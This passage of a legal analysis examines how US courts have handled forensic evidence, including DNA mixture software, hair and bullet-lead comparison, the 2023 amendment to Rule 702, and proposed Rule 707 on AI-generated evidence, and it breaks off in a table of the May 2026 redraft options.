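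On balance, the fight over laboratory practice was worthwhile because it uncovered false matches and led to better procedures. The fight over statistics was reasonable in 1991, when the subgroup data were thin, but harder to justify by 1995. Most courts kept admitting DNA throughout, so the delay probably lost fewer convictions than the number of hostile opinions suggests. Still, after April 1992, judges who excluded a match because scientists disagreed about the odds would have done better to admit it with the cautious figure (1 in 6 million in the worked example) and let the defense argue that even this was too high.

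## DNA software: a settled technique that changed

By the late 1990s, most judges no longer asked prosecutors to prove that DNA profiling worked. Laboratories then began using it on much harder samples. They once needed thousands of cells, usually from a visible stain. They can now get a profile from the few skin cells someone leaves on a gun, as Butler, Iyer and colleagues explain in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. These samples often contain a mixture of DNA because several people may have touched the same gun.

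Lawyers and judges called all of this DNA evidence, and most of the laboratory work was the same, but the interpretation was different. In the older cases, an analyst usually compared one person's profile with another's. With a complex mixture, someone first had to work out which profiles it might contain, and the earlier rulings had not settled how to do that.

### Why mixtures defeat simple matching

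Today's test copies short stretches of DNA at about two dozen sites, measures their lengths and plots them as peaks on a chart. The position of a peak shows how many repeats a variant has, and its height shows roughly how much of that variant was in the sample. One person has at most two variants at a site, so an analyst can read a single person's profile directly from the chart.

In a mixture, the peaks overlap. John Butler's textbook *Advanced Topics in Forensic DNA Typing* gives an example of four people whose variants at one site are 10 and 11, 10 and 12, 10 and 10, and 11 and 12. Together they produce only three peaks, which two people could also have produced.

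This is worse when DNA is scarce, because the copying may miss one of a contributor's variants, pick up a stray fragment, or create small false peaks, called stutter, next to real ones. A suspect may therefore still be a contributor when one of his variants is missing, and finding all of them doesn't show that they came from one person.

At first, examiners decided by eye which peaks to count, then estimated what share of the population could have contributed to the sample. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded that this method was too subjective to be valid. In one Virginia case, the prosecutor told jurors that the odds of a chance match were 1 in 1.1 billion, and the defendant was sentenced to death. A later analysis gave reasonable grounds for putting those odds at about 1 in 2.

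PCAST also described an experiment with a DNA mixture from a Georgia rape case. The two original examiners knew that another suspect had implicated the defendant, and both said they could not exclude him. When researchers gave the same data to 17 examiners without that information, only one agreed and 12 excluded him. In 2015, Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate some old results, and one changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The state's main laboratory system listed more than 24,000 mixture cases that might need review.

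Courts had accepted these mixture statistics too early. The examiners were making judgments much like those of voiceprint examiners, but they benefited from DNA's reputation.

### How the software computes a likelihood ratio

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's profile explains the peaks on a DNA chart, compared with a stranger's. Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one site, the victim has variants 10 and 11, and the chart shows peaks at 10, 11 and 12, with the tallest at 11. If no peaks are missing, the second person must have a 12 and either a 10, an 11 or another 12.

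In this hypothetical example, variants 10, 11 and 12 make up 20, 30 and 10 percent of the variants in the population. The third column below gives invented estimates of the probability of these peaks in each case.

| Second person's variants | Share of population | Probability of these peaks | Likelihood ratio for a suspect with these variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 12 | 6% | 60% | 15 |
| 10 and 12 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |
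| 12 and 12 | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |

The probability of these peaks if the second person is a random stranger is (0.06 × 0.60) + (0.04 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.02), or about 0.04. For a suspect with 11 and 12, the ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.04, or about 15. For a suspect with two 12s, the ratio is 0.5, so the peaks are twice as probable if the DNA came from a stranger. The older method ignores peak heights, so it would treat all three suspects alike, as members of the 11 percent of people who fit. The program multiplies the ratios from different sites, so six sites with a ratio of 15 each would give about 11 million.

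The result can depend heavily on how the program treats missing variants. Suppose the suspect has variants 12 and 13, and 13 makes up 5 percent of variants. If the program treats a 13 as easy to miss and gives these peaks a 20 percent probability, his ratio is about 4.7. If it gives them 1 percent, the ratio is about 0.25, which makes the same chart evidence in his favor.

Real programs estimate these probabilities by trial and error. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State v. Caneiro* (2025), Judge Marc Lemieux describes how one program, STRmix, starts from a random guess about the profiles and the amounts of DNA. It then tests at least hundreds of thousands of other combinations to find those that best explain the peaks. Because the start is random, two runs can give slightly different ratios. An analyst still has to enter how many people contributed to the sample.

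### The 2016 review

By 2014 there were at least eight such programs. The two most widely used were STRmix, which John Buckleton of a New Zealand government institute helped develop, and TrueAllele, from a Pittsburgh company that Mark Perlin co-founded. PCAST called the software a major improvement over examiners' judgment, but found published evidence of validity only for mixtures with at most three contributors, in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and the total amount of DNA met the program's minimum.

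PCAST found few tests beyond that range. The published studies of four-person mixtures had used 7 and 17 different mixtures for TrueAllele, and 2 and 3 for STRmix. The software's developers had done most of the studies. PCAST noted that a medical laboratory would typically validate an important test on hundreds of samples, and that preparing hundreds of DNA mixtures takes a few weeks or less.

The developers objected. STRmix's team questioned the scientific basis of the 20 percent limit, given the studies already published. Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, counts 34 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. It says a 2015 study showed that the program was reliable with up to five unknown contributors, and for a contributor who supplied only 1 percent of the DNA.

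PCAST then met with both developers. Buckleton agreed that different kinds of mixtures needed testing, PCAST (2017) reports, but Perlin argued that testing was unnecessary because his software's likelihood ratio could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. PCAST rightly rejected this argument. In the example above, the arithmetic is correct under either assumption about missing variants, but the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions.

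The developers had a better argument about the 20 percent figure, which marked the limit of what outsiders could check in 2016, not a point at which the software was known to fail. PCAST expected the range to grow as more studies appeared, and many of the tests already existed but were unpublished. A judge in 2016 still had good reason to be cautious about a contributor who supplied less than 20 percent of the DNA, because the defense could not examine unpublished tests.

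### People v. Hillary

In October 2011, someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in his apartment in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. Police took dozens of DNA samples, and the laboratory excluded Hillary from every one it could compare except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

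The State Police laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Prosecutors charged Hillary anyway and had the same data sent to Buckleton's institute for analysis with STRmix. PCAST says that the programs gave different results on whether the sample contained a contribution from Hillary, about 1 percent of the DNA.

STRmix needs six settings specific to the laboratory that produced the data. The State Police laboratory had never validated STRmix, so Buckleton had to find values elsewhere. According to the St. Lawrence County Court's decision in *People v. Hillary* (2016), he told Judge Felix Catena that validation in that laboratory was the best practice and that he had done the "next best". He set the rate of stray fragments at zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. He also said STRmix could tolerate slight inaccuracies in some settings.

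Cybergenetics objected to another choice, Buckleton's decision to ignore peaks below 50 units of height. The company says that at a validated threshold of 30 units, STRmix would have excluded Hillary. Cybergenetics is a competitor, so its assessment isn't neutral, but another laboratory could test the claim by running the program again.

In August 2016, Catena held that scientists generally accepted STRmix but that prosecutors could not use its result in this case because the software had not been validated at the State Police laboratory. The prosecution complained that it had been given no chance to present evidence on this point. In a second ruling in September, also called *People v. Hillary* (2016), the court rejected the complaint and noted that it had asked prosecutors directly about internal validation. Hillary was later acquitted.

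The same year, another New York court, the Niagara County Court, admitted STRmix evidence in *People v. Bullard-Daniel* (2016). There, the laboratory's director testified about the laboratory's own validation of the program. The two rulings are consistent, though a lawyer who looked only at the software's name would think they conflict.

### United States v. Gissantaner

Daniel Gissantaner's neighbors told police that he had a gun, which was illegal because he had a felony conviction. Officers found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate. The Michigan State Police laboratory concluded that the pistol had DNA from three people, and the STRmix software attributed 68, 25 and 7 percent of it to them. Gissantaner fit the third contributor, who had left about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or eight or nine cells' worth. The likelihood ratio was 49 million, meaning that the DNA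 results were 49 million times as likely if he was a contributor as if he was not.

In 2019, Judge Janet Neff excluded the result. According to *Expert Testimony*, a legal outline on a federal court's website, the sample fell outside PCAST's range. It was below the minimum size, there was plausible evidence of a fourth contributor, and the minor contributor had supplied far less than 20 percent of the DNA. Neff was troubled that the laboratory's validation summary mentioned no samples like this one. The supplementary data listed some, but without their likelihood ratios or false positive rates.

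In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit reversed the district judge's decision. He pointed out that Michigan and the FBI had both tested STRmix on DNA contributions smaller than Gissantaner's. Michigan's tests included one person's 4 percent share of a mixture and another contribution of only 26 picograms. A published article had also combined validation data from 31 laboratories. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed STRmix, at least two of them written by people unconnected with its development, and Sutton held that peer review does not require independent authors.

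He also cited a study that compared DNA mixtures with 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix produced ratios that wrongly favored including them about 1 percent of the time, and most of those ratios were low. This is good evidence that the program seldom includes the wrong person, but 300,000 people are too few to confirm a ratio of 49 million. The FBI's early database comparisons were likewise too few to confirm odds of 1 in 200 million.

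Sutton was puzzled that Neff would trust STRmix to calculate the 7 percent share but not to identify whose DNA it was. But a program could estimate the share accurately and still identify the wrong person. Sutton quoted PCAST's praise for the software but did not discuss PCAST's 20 percent limit.

By 2021 there was more evidence than PCAST had seen, and enough to make admission defensible. But both courts could have handled the missing error rates better. The government had offered Neff more validation data, and she declined it. Sutton left any remaining gaps to cross-examination, although how often the method errs on samples like Gissantaner's is central to whether the expert applied it reliably. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 makes it harder to leave that question to the jury.

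### State v. Pickett and the source code

A validation study may miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, so defense lawyers began asking for the software's source code. Companies replied that it was a trade secret.

In April 2017, two Jersey City police officers saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested the men, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the path one of them, Corey Pickett, had taken. Conventional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask. The samples from the revolver were unsuitable for conventional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked him to the revolver.

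Perlin testified about TrueAllele for two days at a *Frye* hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the program's source code and its records of testing, bugs and changes, but the trial judge refused. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need can see the code of a novel program under a protective order. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including support from experts), how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property, and anything else particular to the case.

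The state attorney general's office had argued that nobody needed the code to evaluate the program, according to the Associated Press (2021). Testing on known samples is the more direct way to measure error rates, but the Appellate Division had examples of code reviews that found problems. One that New Jersey's supreme court ordered for a breathalyzer revealed significant errors. The Appellate Division also wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix's code in 2015 that led to misleading results, though STRmix's developers disputed the court's account.

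The New Jersey court's most serious example was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The court wrote that a 2017 review, done after a federal judge unsealed the code, showed that the program was unreliable and did not work as intended, and that the city had to stop using it.

The judges also criticized how other courts had come to accept TrueAllele. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* reports that they called a line of rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on one remark in an early case, *Foley*, without scrutinizing it. Courts had relied on *Raymond* in much the same way in the voiceprint cases.

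### The NIST review

NIST published a draft of its review of DNA mixtures in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. Butler and colleagues conclude that probabilistic genotyping is the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but they found that public validation data lacked the detail outsiders need to assess the method's reliability. Several laboratories invited the team to examine their data privately. The team declined because readers still could not check the data and would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

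The team set out to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation in general, but gave up on doing so for the software's likelihood ratios. One reason is that no sample has a single correct ratio to compare results with. Researchers can know who contributed to a test mixture, but the ratio also depends on the model, settings and assumptions. Another is that an average over many kinds of samples is a poor guide to a particular one. The review instead recommends judging each result against tests on known samples of similar complexity.

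That is sensible scientific advice, though it gives a trial judge no simple figure to rely on. STRmix also can't show how DNA reached an object. Even if it identified Gissantaner correctly, his few cells might have got onto the pistol through his roommate's hands.

### Precedent by name, validation by version

A validation study covers one version of a program, used by a particular laboratory on a certain range of samples. But courts usually cite earlier rulings by program name. In *Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit listed nine decisions in favor of STRmix as evidence of general acceptance, without comparing their versions or samples. It added that the Second Circuit had found in 2020 that scientists accepted FST, even though only one laboratory had used it. According to the New Jersey court, the code review had discredited FST three years earlier.

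*Caneiro* shows a more careful approach. Paul Caneiro was accused of murdering four relatives in 2018. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, tested evidence with STRmix 2.5.11, and the New Jersey State Police later used version 2.8.0. In 2024, the state's supreme court ordered the trial court to examine both versions. After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux admitted the results from both in March 2025. He treated the ordinary laboratory steps as settled and concentrated on the software and on each laboratory's validation.

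The Superior Court of New Jersey also heard that laboratories set different limits. Bode and a county laboratory in New Jersey both accept mixtures of up to four people, but the county laboratory also won't compare anyone with a contributor who supplied 2 percent of the DNA or less.

A laboratory's own rules can change the result even when the software stays the same. Bode had excluded one of the five people it compared with a certain sample. During the hearing, a defense lawyer ran that comparison through STRmix and got a ratio of 9,730 in favor of including the person. The result alarmed the analyst until she found the cause. She had originally excluded people at sites where the program allowed for a missing variant, and Bode had since stopped doing that. The new ratio was still too low for Bode to report, but a court that knew only the software version, STRmix 2.5.11, could not have known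 which rule the analyst had followed.

A full hearing on every release would be impractical, since *Caneiro* took three years from the defense's first motion to the ruling. Running the old and new versions on the same known mixtures would be much quicker, and Boston University has published 25,000 profiles that researchers can use for this. Judges could ask for such a comparison on samples like the one in the case, and hold a longer hearing if the results differed. The comparison would not reveal a fault that both versions share, so the defense would still sometimes need the source code. This approach might also suit AI systems that change between releases.

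## Hair and bullet-lead comparison: admitted without a contest and withdrawn late

The polygraph, voiceprints and DNA profiling are well documented because people fought over them in court. Unchallenged techniques leave few published opinions, so the famous disputes may make courts' usual treatment of new methods look better than it is. Microscopic hair comparison and bullet-lead analysis are a useful check because defense lawyers seldom contested either until DNA tests and outside scientists had exposed the problems. Prosecutors used hair comparison for over a century and bullet-lead analysis for about forty years.

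### How hair comparison reached juries

Courts first heard hair evidence from ordinary witnesses. Fabricant and Carrington (2015), in *The Shifted Paradigm*, describe an 1869 Massachusetts ruling that let a lay witness testify that hairs on a club resembled the dead victim's. Experts with microscopes later replaced lay witnesses. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, date the first American opinion on the microscopic method to 1882 and the method's widespread use to the 1970s.

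The examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with a sample of about 50 hairs from the suspect, looking at more than 20 features. Because one person's hairs vary, even on the same part of the body, some examiners declared a hair consistent with the suspect if its features fell within the range of the whole sample, even when no single hair in the sample had all of them. This made matches easier to find. An examiner could properly say only that the suspect might be the source, because nobody knew how many other people's hairs would have fit as well.

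In 1974 Barry Gaudette, a Canadian forensic scientist, estimated that two people's head hairs would match by chance about once in 4,500 comparisons, but critics pointed out that his examiners knew the hairs came from different people. Gaudette wrote in 1976 that an examiner should not name one person as the source of a hair. Senior FBI representatives had accepted this by 1985, when the bureau hosted a symposium on hair comparison. But the FBI adopted no formal guidance afterward, and its examiners had no written standards for explaining hair results in court until 2012, according to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015).

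*Bad Hair* (Garrett, 2016) describes the case of Santae Tribble, who stood trial in Washington in 1980 for a murder committed when he was 17. Several witnesses placed him in Maryland at the time. An FBI examiner testified that hairs from the killer's stocking mask matched Tribble's in all microscopic characteristics. The examiner added that he had very rarely seen two people's hairs look the same. The prosecutor then told jurors there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. Tribble spent 23 years in prison. In 2012, DNA tests showed that the 13 hairs came from three other people and a dog.

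### The FBI's review

Tribble's exoneration and two others led the FBI to review its old hair cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement. An examiner might imply that a hair could have come from only one person, attach a probability to a match, or use the number of hairs he had examined in his career as if it were an error rate. The FBI has released two sets of figures, which Cole and colleagues compiled:

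| Material reviewed | Number | With overstatements |
|---|---|---|
| Trial transcripts, by March 2015 | 268 | 257 (96%) |
| Trial transcripts, by June 2018 | 484 | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports, by June 2018 | 1,729 | 856 (50%) |

The lower figure for laboratory reports suggests that examiners claimed more on the witness stand than they were willing to put in writing. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90% of Cases* (2015), the joint news release, added that at least 35 of the 268 defendants had received death sentences and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. States had executed nine of these defendants, and five had died of other causes on death row. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had overstated their results in testimony or in a report.

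These percentages count misleading testimony rather than wrong matches, since an examiner could overstate a match that was correct. The best evidence about wrong matches is a 2002 study by Max Houck and the FBI's Bruce Budowle, which Fabricant and Carrington summarize. FBI examiners had used microscopes to associate 80 hairs with particular people, and mitochondrial DNA tests excluded nine of those hairs, or about 11 percent. The true number of wrong matches may be higher because mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so the tests usually can't distinguish people who share a maternal ancestor.

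Careful wording might not have solved the problem. Cole and colleagues found at least 129 false convictions that rested partly on hair comparison. State and local examiners, many of whom had trained at the FBI, overstated their findings in only 39 percent of the exoneration cases where they had linked a hair to the defendant. In the rest, they used phrases the FBI considers appropriate, such as "similar" or "consistent with". Every defendant was later exonerated, and most cases included other evidence, so the study can't show how much the hair mattered to each jury. But it gives some reason to doubt that jurors discount a match when the expert describes it modestly.

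### Bullet lead: good chemistry and an unsupported inference

Investigators compared the lead in bullets when they had no gun to test, or when a bullet was too damaged to show marks from the barrel. FBI chemists measured seven elements, including antimony and copper, in the crime-scene bullet and the suspect's cartridges. If the amounts were indistinguishable, an examiner testified that the bullets probably came from the same "source". The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found the measurements accurate and the choice of elements sensible.

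The comparison was weaker. The FBI's written procedure used "chaining", which put bullets in one group if each was indistinguishable from the next. Suppose three bullets contain 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 percent antimony, and each measurement could be off by 0.012 either way. The first bullet's range overlaps the second's, and the second's overlaps the third's, so all three go into one group even though the first and third are clearly different. FBI staff told the reviewers they no longer used chaining, but they had not written down the method that replaced it.

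The worst problem with bullet-lead comparison was deciding what a match meant. The National Research Council found that a single uniform batch of lead could produce anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million bullets, while American factories made about 9 billion a year. The matching batch might therefore account for one in 750,000 of a year's bullets or one in about 260, and the examiner couldn't tell which. Separate batches could also have the same composition, and nobody knew how often this happened. One box could contain bullets from as many as 14 batches, so linking a bullet to the suspect's box was misleading. No one had usable data on where the bullets from a batch were sold, which mattered because a small town's only store might stock thousands of them.

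When the report came out, the FBI responded in *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis* that about 50 peer-reviewed publications supported its technique. But articles on measuring lead accurately can't show how many other people own bullets with the same composition. A judge could have asked about this decades earlier, and bullet manufacturers could have supplied part of the answer.

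The National Research Council would still have let experts say that matching bullets were more likely to share a batch. The FBI suspended the test anyway, studied the recommendations for 14 months, and abandoned the test in September 2005. The FBI (2007) later explained in a press release that neither scientists nor manufacturers could definitively evaluate what a match meant. It had used the test in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had introduced the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them.

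Early in 2005, during the suspension, a New Jersey appeals court rejected the test's validity and reversed a murder conviction, although the state's supreme court had approved bullet-lead testimony in 1999 (Post, 2005, *FBI bullet test misses target*). *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher, 2005) traces that challenge to Jacqueline Behn, who was trying to clear her brother Michael. William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, had published some of the main criticism. As in *Castro*, the scrutiny came from a determined defense and a scientist who no longer had a stake in the result.

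### Courts that cited other courts

A few judges questioned hair comparison. In 1995 a federal judge in Oklahoma, reviewing the case of Ronald Williamson, a death row prisoner, found the hair evidence scientifically unreliable even if the examiner had followed accepted procedures. An appeals court held that the judge had applied the wrong standard for reviewing a state conviction. DNA tests cleared Williamson in 1999. *Microscopic Hair Comparisons* (Giannelli, 2010) quotes a later decision that admitted hair evidence because the "overwhelming majority of courts" had done so.

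Bitemark rulings show most clearly how this reasoning spreads. Florida's supreme court approved bitemark evidence in Ted Bundy's 1984 appeal partly by comparing it to hair evidence, which courts already admitted. In 1988, West Virginia's highest court declared bitemark comparison reliable enough that no hearing was needed, noting that all 21 jurisdictions to consider the question had allowed it. Fabricant and Carrington found that Mississippi's supreme court later relied on a Wisconsin ruling against Robert Stinson when it upheld Levon Brooks's conviction. DNA tests exonerated both men, but courts could still cite the two rulings as precedent.

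Twenty-one rulings are strong evidence for a method only if the courts examined it independently. If 20 of them followed the first, together they contain no more information about bitemarks than one ruling does. Courts have good reason to cite precedent, since they can't rehear the basics of chemistry in every drug case, and *Kumho Tire* allows for this. But judges went wrong when they took a method's reliability for granted only because other judges had.

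The National Academy of Sciences reviewed forensic science as a whole in 2009 and called the courts "utterly ineffective" at dealing with unvalidated methods. *Forensic Science* (Giannelli, 2017) reports that most courts kept admitting the same evidence. Giannelli quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, who observed that a busy trial judge can cite decades of case law to refuse a hearing and expect the appeals court to agree.

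### Why rulemakers amended the general rule

In its 2016 review, PCAST asked the Advisory Committee for a manual and an official note on how judges should assess forensic comparisons. The committee could not issue a note without amending a rule, so it considered which rule to change. The papers for its 2017 conference on forensic evidence, which include Capra's *Rulemaking Possibilities*, contain one ambitious proposal. Bernstein and the lawyer Eric Lasker wanted Rule 702 to state that it overrode any conflicting precedent. Nathan Schachtman, another lawyer, agreed that many judges were evading the rule, but warned that opening its fairly good text to revision would invite lobbying to weaken it.

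The committee also discussed a separate rule for forensic testimony, which could have required studies showing that a method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate. Supporters argued that judges had enforced Rule 702 against experts in civil cases but rarely against crime laboratories, and that only a rule naming forensic evidence would change this. Opponents replied that the new rule would overlap with Rule 702, that "forensic" was hard to define, and that detailed scientific requirements would become outdated. The committee decided against the rule. It also dropped a proposed paragraph against overstating results after the Justice Department objected that its own limits on examiners' testimony should be given time to work.

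The 2023 amendment instead clarified the proponent's burden and required that an expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method. The accompanying note advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective. This might have stopped the examiner in Tribble's case from implying that a coincidental match was very unlikely. But it would not have covered the one-in-10-million figure, which the prosecutor gave the jury.

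The opponents were right that a special rule would have caused arguments about its scope. But their solution depends on the same judges who had neglected the earlier text, and it leaves the old precedents in place. Shelton, in *New rules for better science in forensic science*, writes that many judges had admitted forensic evidence because it had "always" come in, and that some had made the defense prove it unreliable. He thinks the amendment gives judges a push they needed. Michigan's supreme court adopted it for the state's courts in March 2024, effective that May.

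The clearest signs of change so far are in civil cases. In May 2025 the full Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages in *EcoFactor v. Google* because an expert's opinion was not based on sufficient facts. That August, in *Engilis v. Monsanto*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a weedkiller for a man's cancer, and said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admission. Neither ruling shows that judges have become stricter with prosecutors' forensic experts, who prompted the 2017 conference.

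### Reopening old convictions

A better rule for future trials doesn't help people already in prison. Federal courts generally won't overturn a state conviction because of new evidence of innocence unless there was also a constitutional violation. For years, courts rejected Han Tak Lee's challenges on procedural grounds, although fire scientists had discredited the arson evidence against him. In 2014, after he had served about 25 years, a federal magistrate judge called much of that evidence "little more than superstition" and recommended his release.

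Prisoners also need to find out that the science has changed. When the FBI ended bullet-lead testing, it wrote to about 300 laboratories and agencies that had received positive results and asked them to inform prosecutors. *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* (Sniffen, 2005) reported that the bureau had not determined that those results were wrong. Two years later, reporters and the Innocence Project found cases that needed review, and the FBI sent more letters and began collecting transcripts. In the hair review, NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* identifies old transcripts as the main obstacle to finishing.

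The Justice Department agreed not to object on the basis of deadlines or similar grounds in federal hair cases, but FBI examiners had given most of their testimony in state trials. Some state judges reopened cases under their existing powers. Forensics Forum's *Decision in Commonwealth v Perror* (2016) reports that a Massachusetts court ordered a new trial because hair testimony had "exceeded scientific standards".

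Texas made this easier by statute in 2013. Under article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, a prisoner can challenge a conviction with scientific evidence that was unavailable at trial or that contradicts what the prosecution used. He must show that he probably would not have been convicted if the jury had heard it. In 2015 the legislature made clear that a change in an expert's own scientific knowledge can count. The state's highest criminal court applied the law in 2018 to overturn Steven Chaney's murder conviction, after a dentist withdrew his testimony that there was only a one in a million chance someone else had left a bitemark on the victim.

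Such successes are uncommon. The Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, found that 15 of the 74 applications decided in the law's first ten years succeeded. About a third of the 74 came from people under a death sentence, and all of those failed. Some applications were surely weak, so the success rate alone doesn't prove that the court was too strict. But most of the successful ones relied on new DNA results, which a prisoner can't get if there is nothing to test.

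## Proposed Rule 707: AI output offered without an expert

The stricter 2023 wording of Rule 702 applies only when an expert testifies, so a party can sometimes avoid it by not calling one. If a detective runs an AI program and reads its answer to the jury, she isn't giving her own opinion, and the program isn't a witness. The Advisory Committee has written two versions of a new Rule 707 to deal with this but has adopted neither.

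Proposed Rule 707 concerns what *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) calls acknowledged AI evidence, which everyone agrees came from an AI system. The paper proposes one rule for this evidence and another for unacknowledged AI evidence, such as a deepfake that a party presents as a real recording. The committee made the same division and has a separate draft rule for deepfakes.

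### How AI output can get around Rule 702

In May 2026, Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, gave the committee an example, which its chair, Furman, included with his report. Police often use a commercial tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of a phone. Owens thought an exact copy might not need an expert to explain it. But if someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the data, the tool is doing work that an expert would normally do.

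Suppose police copy a drug dealer's phone, which has 300 contacts, and an AI tool picks out nine of them as key contacts. One of the nine is now on trial as the dealer's supplier, and prosecutors want the jury to hear that the tool named him. Under existing federal law they have at least three ways to try:

- They can call an analyst who used the tool to reach her own conclusion. Rule 702 applies in full, and prosecutors must show that the method is probably reliable.
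- They can call the detective who ran the tool. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, so the defense can object that she is an expert in disguise. Prosecutors will reply that she has no opinion and is only reporting what was on the screen.
- They can offer a printout with a certificate under Rule 902(13), in which a qualified person vouches for the electronic process that produced it. Nobody has to testify. The defense can still argue that the list is unreliable, but Rule 702 does not clearly require prosecutors to prove otherwise.

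The hearsay rule probably doesn't help the defense, because it covers only statements by people. The judge could exclude the list under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighed the list's value as evidence, but would first need some idea of that value.

That depends on error rates. Suppose a validation study found that the tool picked out 70 percent of a dealer's real accomplices and 2 percent of everyone else in the phone. If 4 of the 300 contacts were accomplices, the tool would name, on average, about three of them and six innocent people. Someone on the list would have roughly a one in three chance of being an accomplice, before the jury considered any other evidence. The detective knows none of these figures, so cross-examining her won't reveal them, and perhaps nobody has done such a study.

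### The 2025 draft

The committee began studying AI in 2023. In November 2024 it agreed to develop two rules, one on deepfakes and one on machine-generated evidence, as Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reported. The committee considered closing the gap by adding a paragraph to Rule 702, but decided against this because it had only just amended that rule, and because a paragraph about machines would be hard to draft and out of place in a rule on experts in general.

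The first version of Rule 707 applied when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a witness. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met the four requirements for expert testimony in Rule 702(a) to (d). The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

In the phone example, prosecutors would have had to meet the same test whether they offered the list through a detective, a printout or an analyst. They would have had to show that the tool worked from enough data, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to this phone.

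The committee approved the draft for publication in spring 2025, and the Standing Committee agreed that June. The comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), and the committee held two public hearings in January. Furman writes that members hoped the comments would help them decide whether any rule was necessary. The committee normally publishes a proposal only when it is ready to change the rules, as one member pointed out in May 2026 during the discussion of deepfakes.

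### What the comments objected to

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments, 59 of them by the deadline. About half of those 59 supported some version of the rule, 27 with revisions and only 3 without qualification. Another 27 opposed the draft, and Furman's breakdown doesn't classify the remaining two.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since machines also generate faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents. The draft's other condition would have excluded most of these, because reading an email doesn't require an expert's opinion. But parties could still have argued in case after case about whether that condition was met and which scientific instruments were simple.

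Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her phrase matches the reason for the rule better than "machine-generated" does. It would leave out the copied messages and cover the list of key contacts. It would also avoid arguments about whether a program such as New York City's discredited DNA software counts as AI, when it could mislead a jury either way.

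A more serious criticism was that the rule would make matters worse. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) summarizes one group's argument that the aim was admirable but the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Critics feared that a rule listing the conditions for using AI without an expert would seem to encourage that use. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, but the critics were also predicting how judges would behave. A cautious judge who now requires an expert might stop doing so once a federal rule set out how to admit AI output without one.

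Other commenters objected to borrowing the test from Rule 702. In written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) released for its first hearing, one witness argued that judges shouldn't have to adapt terms written for human experts to models and algorithms. The witness thought the committee could write standards directly for machine opinions, and that doing so would be worth the extra time.

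Capra, who drafts the committee's rules, answered that experts often present AI output too. A separate standard would subject an expert's testimony about AI to two tests, and output without an expert to only one. In the phone example, the same list could pass or fail depending on whether the analyst or the detective read it out, and prosecutors would choose whichever was easier. His answer is convincing, but it doesn't explain how a judge should decide whether a program has "reliably applied" a method, which the committee had to address in the note.

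### The May 2026 redraft

On May 7, 2026 the committee considered three new versions, which differed mainly in when someone has to produce an expert:

| Version | To persuade the judge to admit the output | In front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| One | Expert always required | Expert not required |
| Two | Expert ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances | Expert not required |
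| Three | Expert always required | Expert required |

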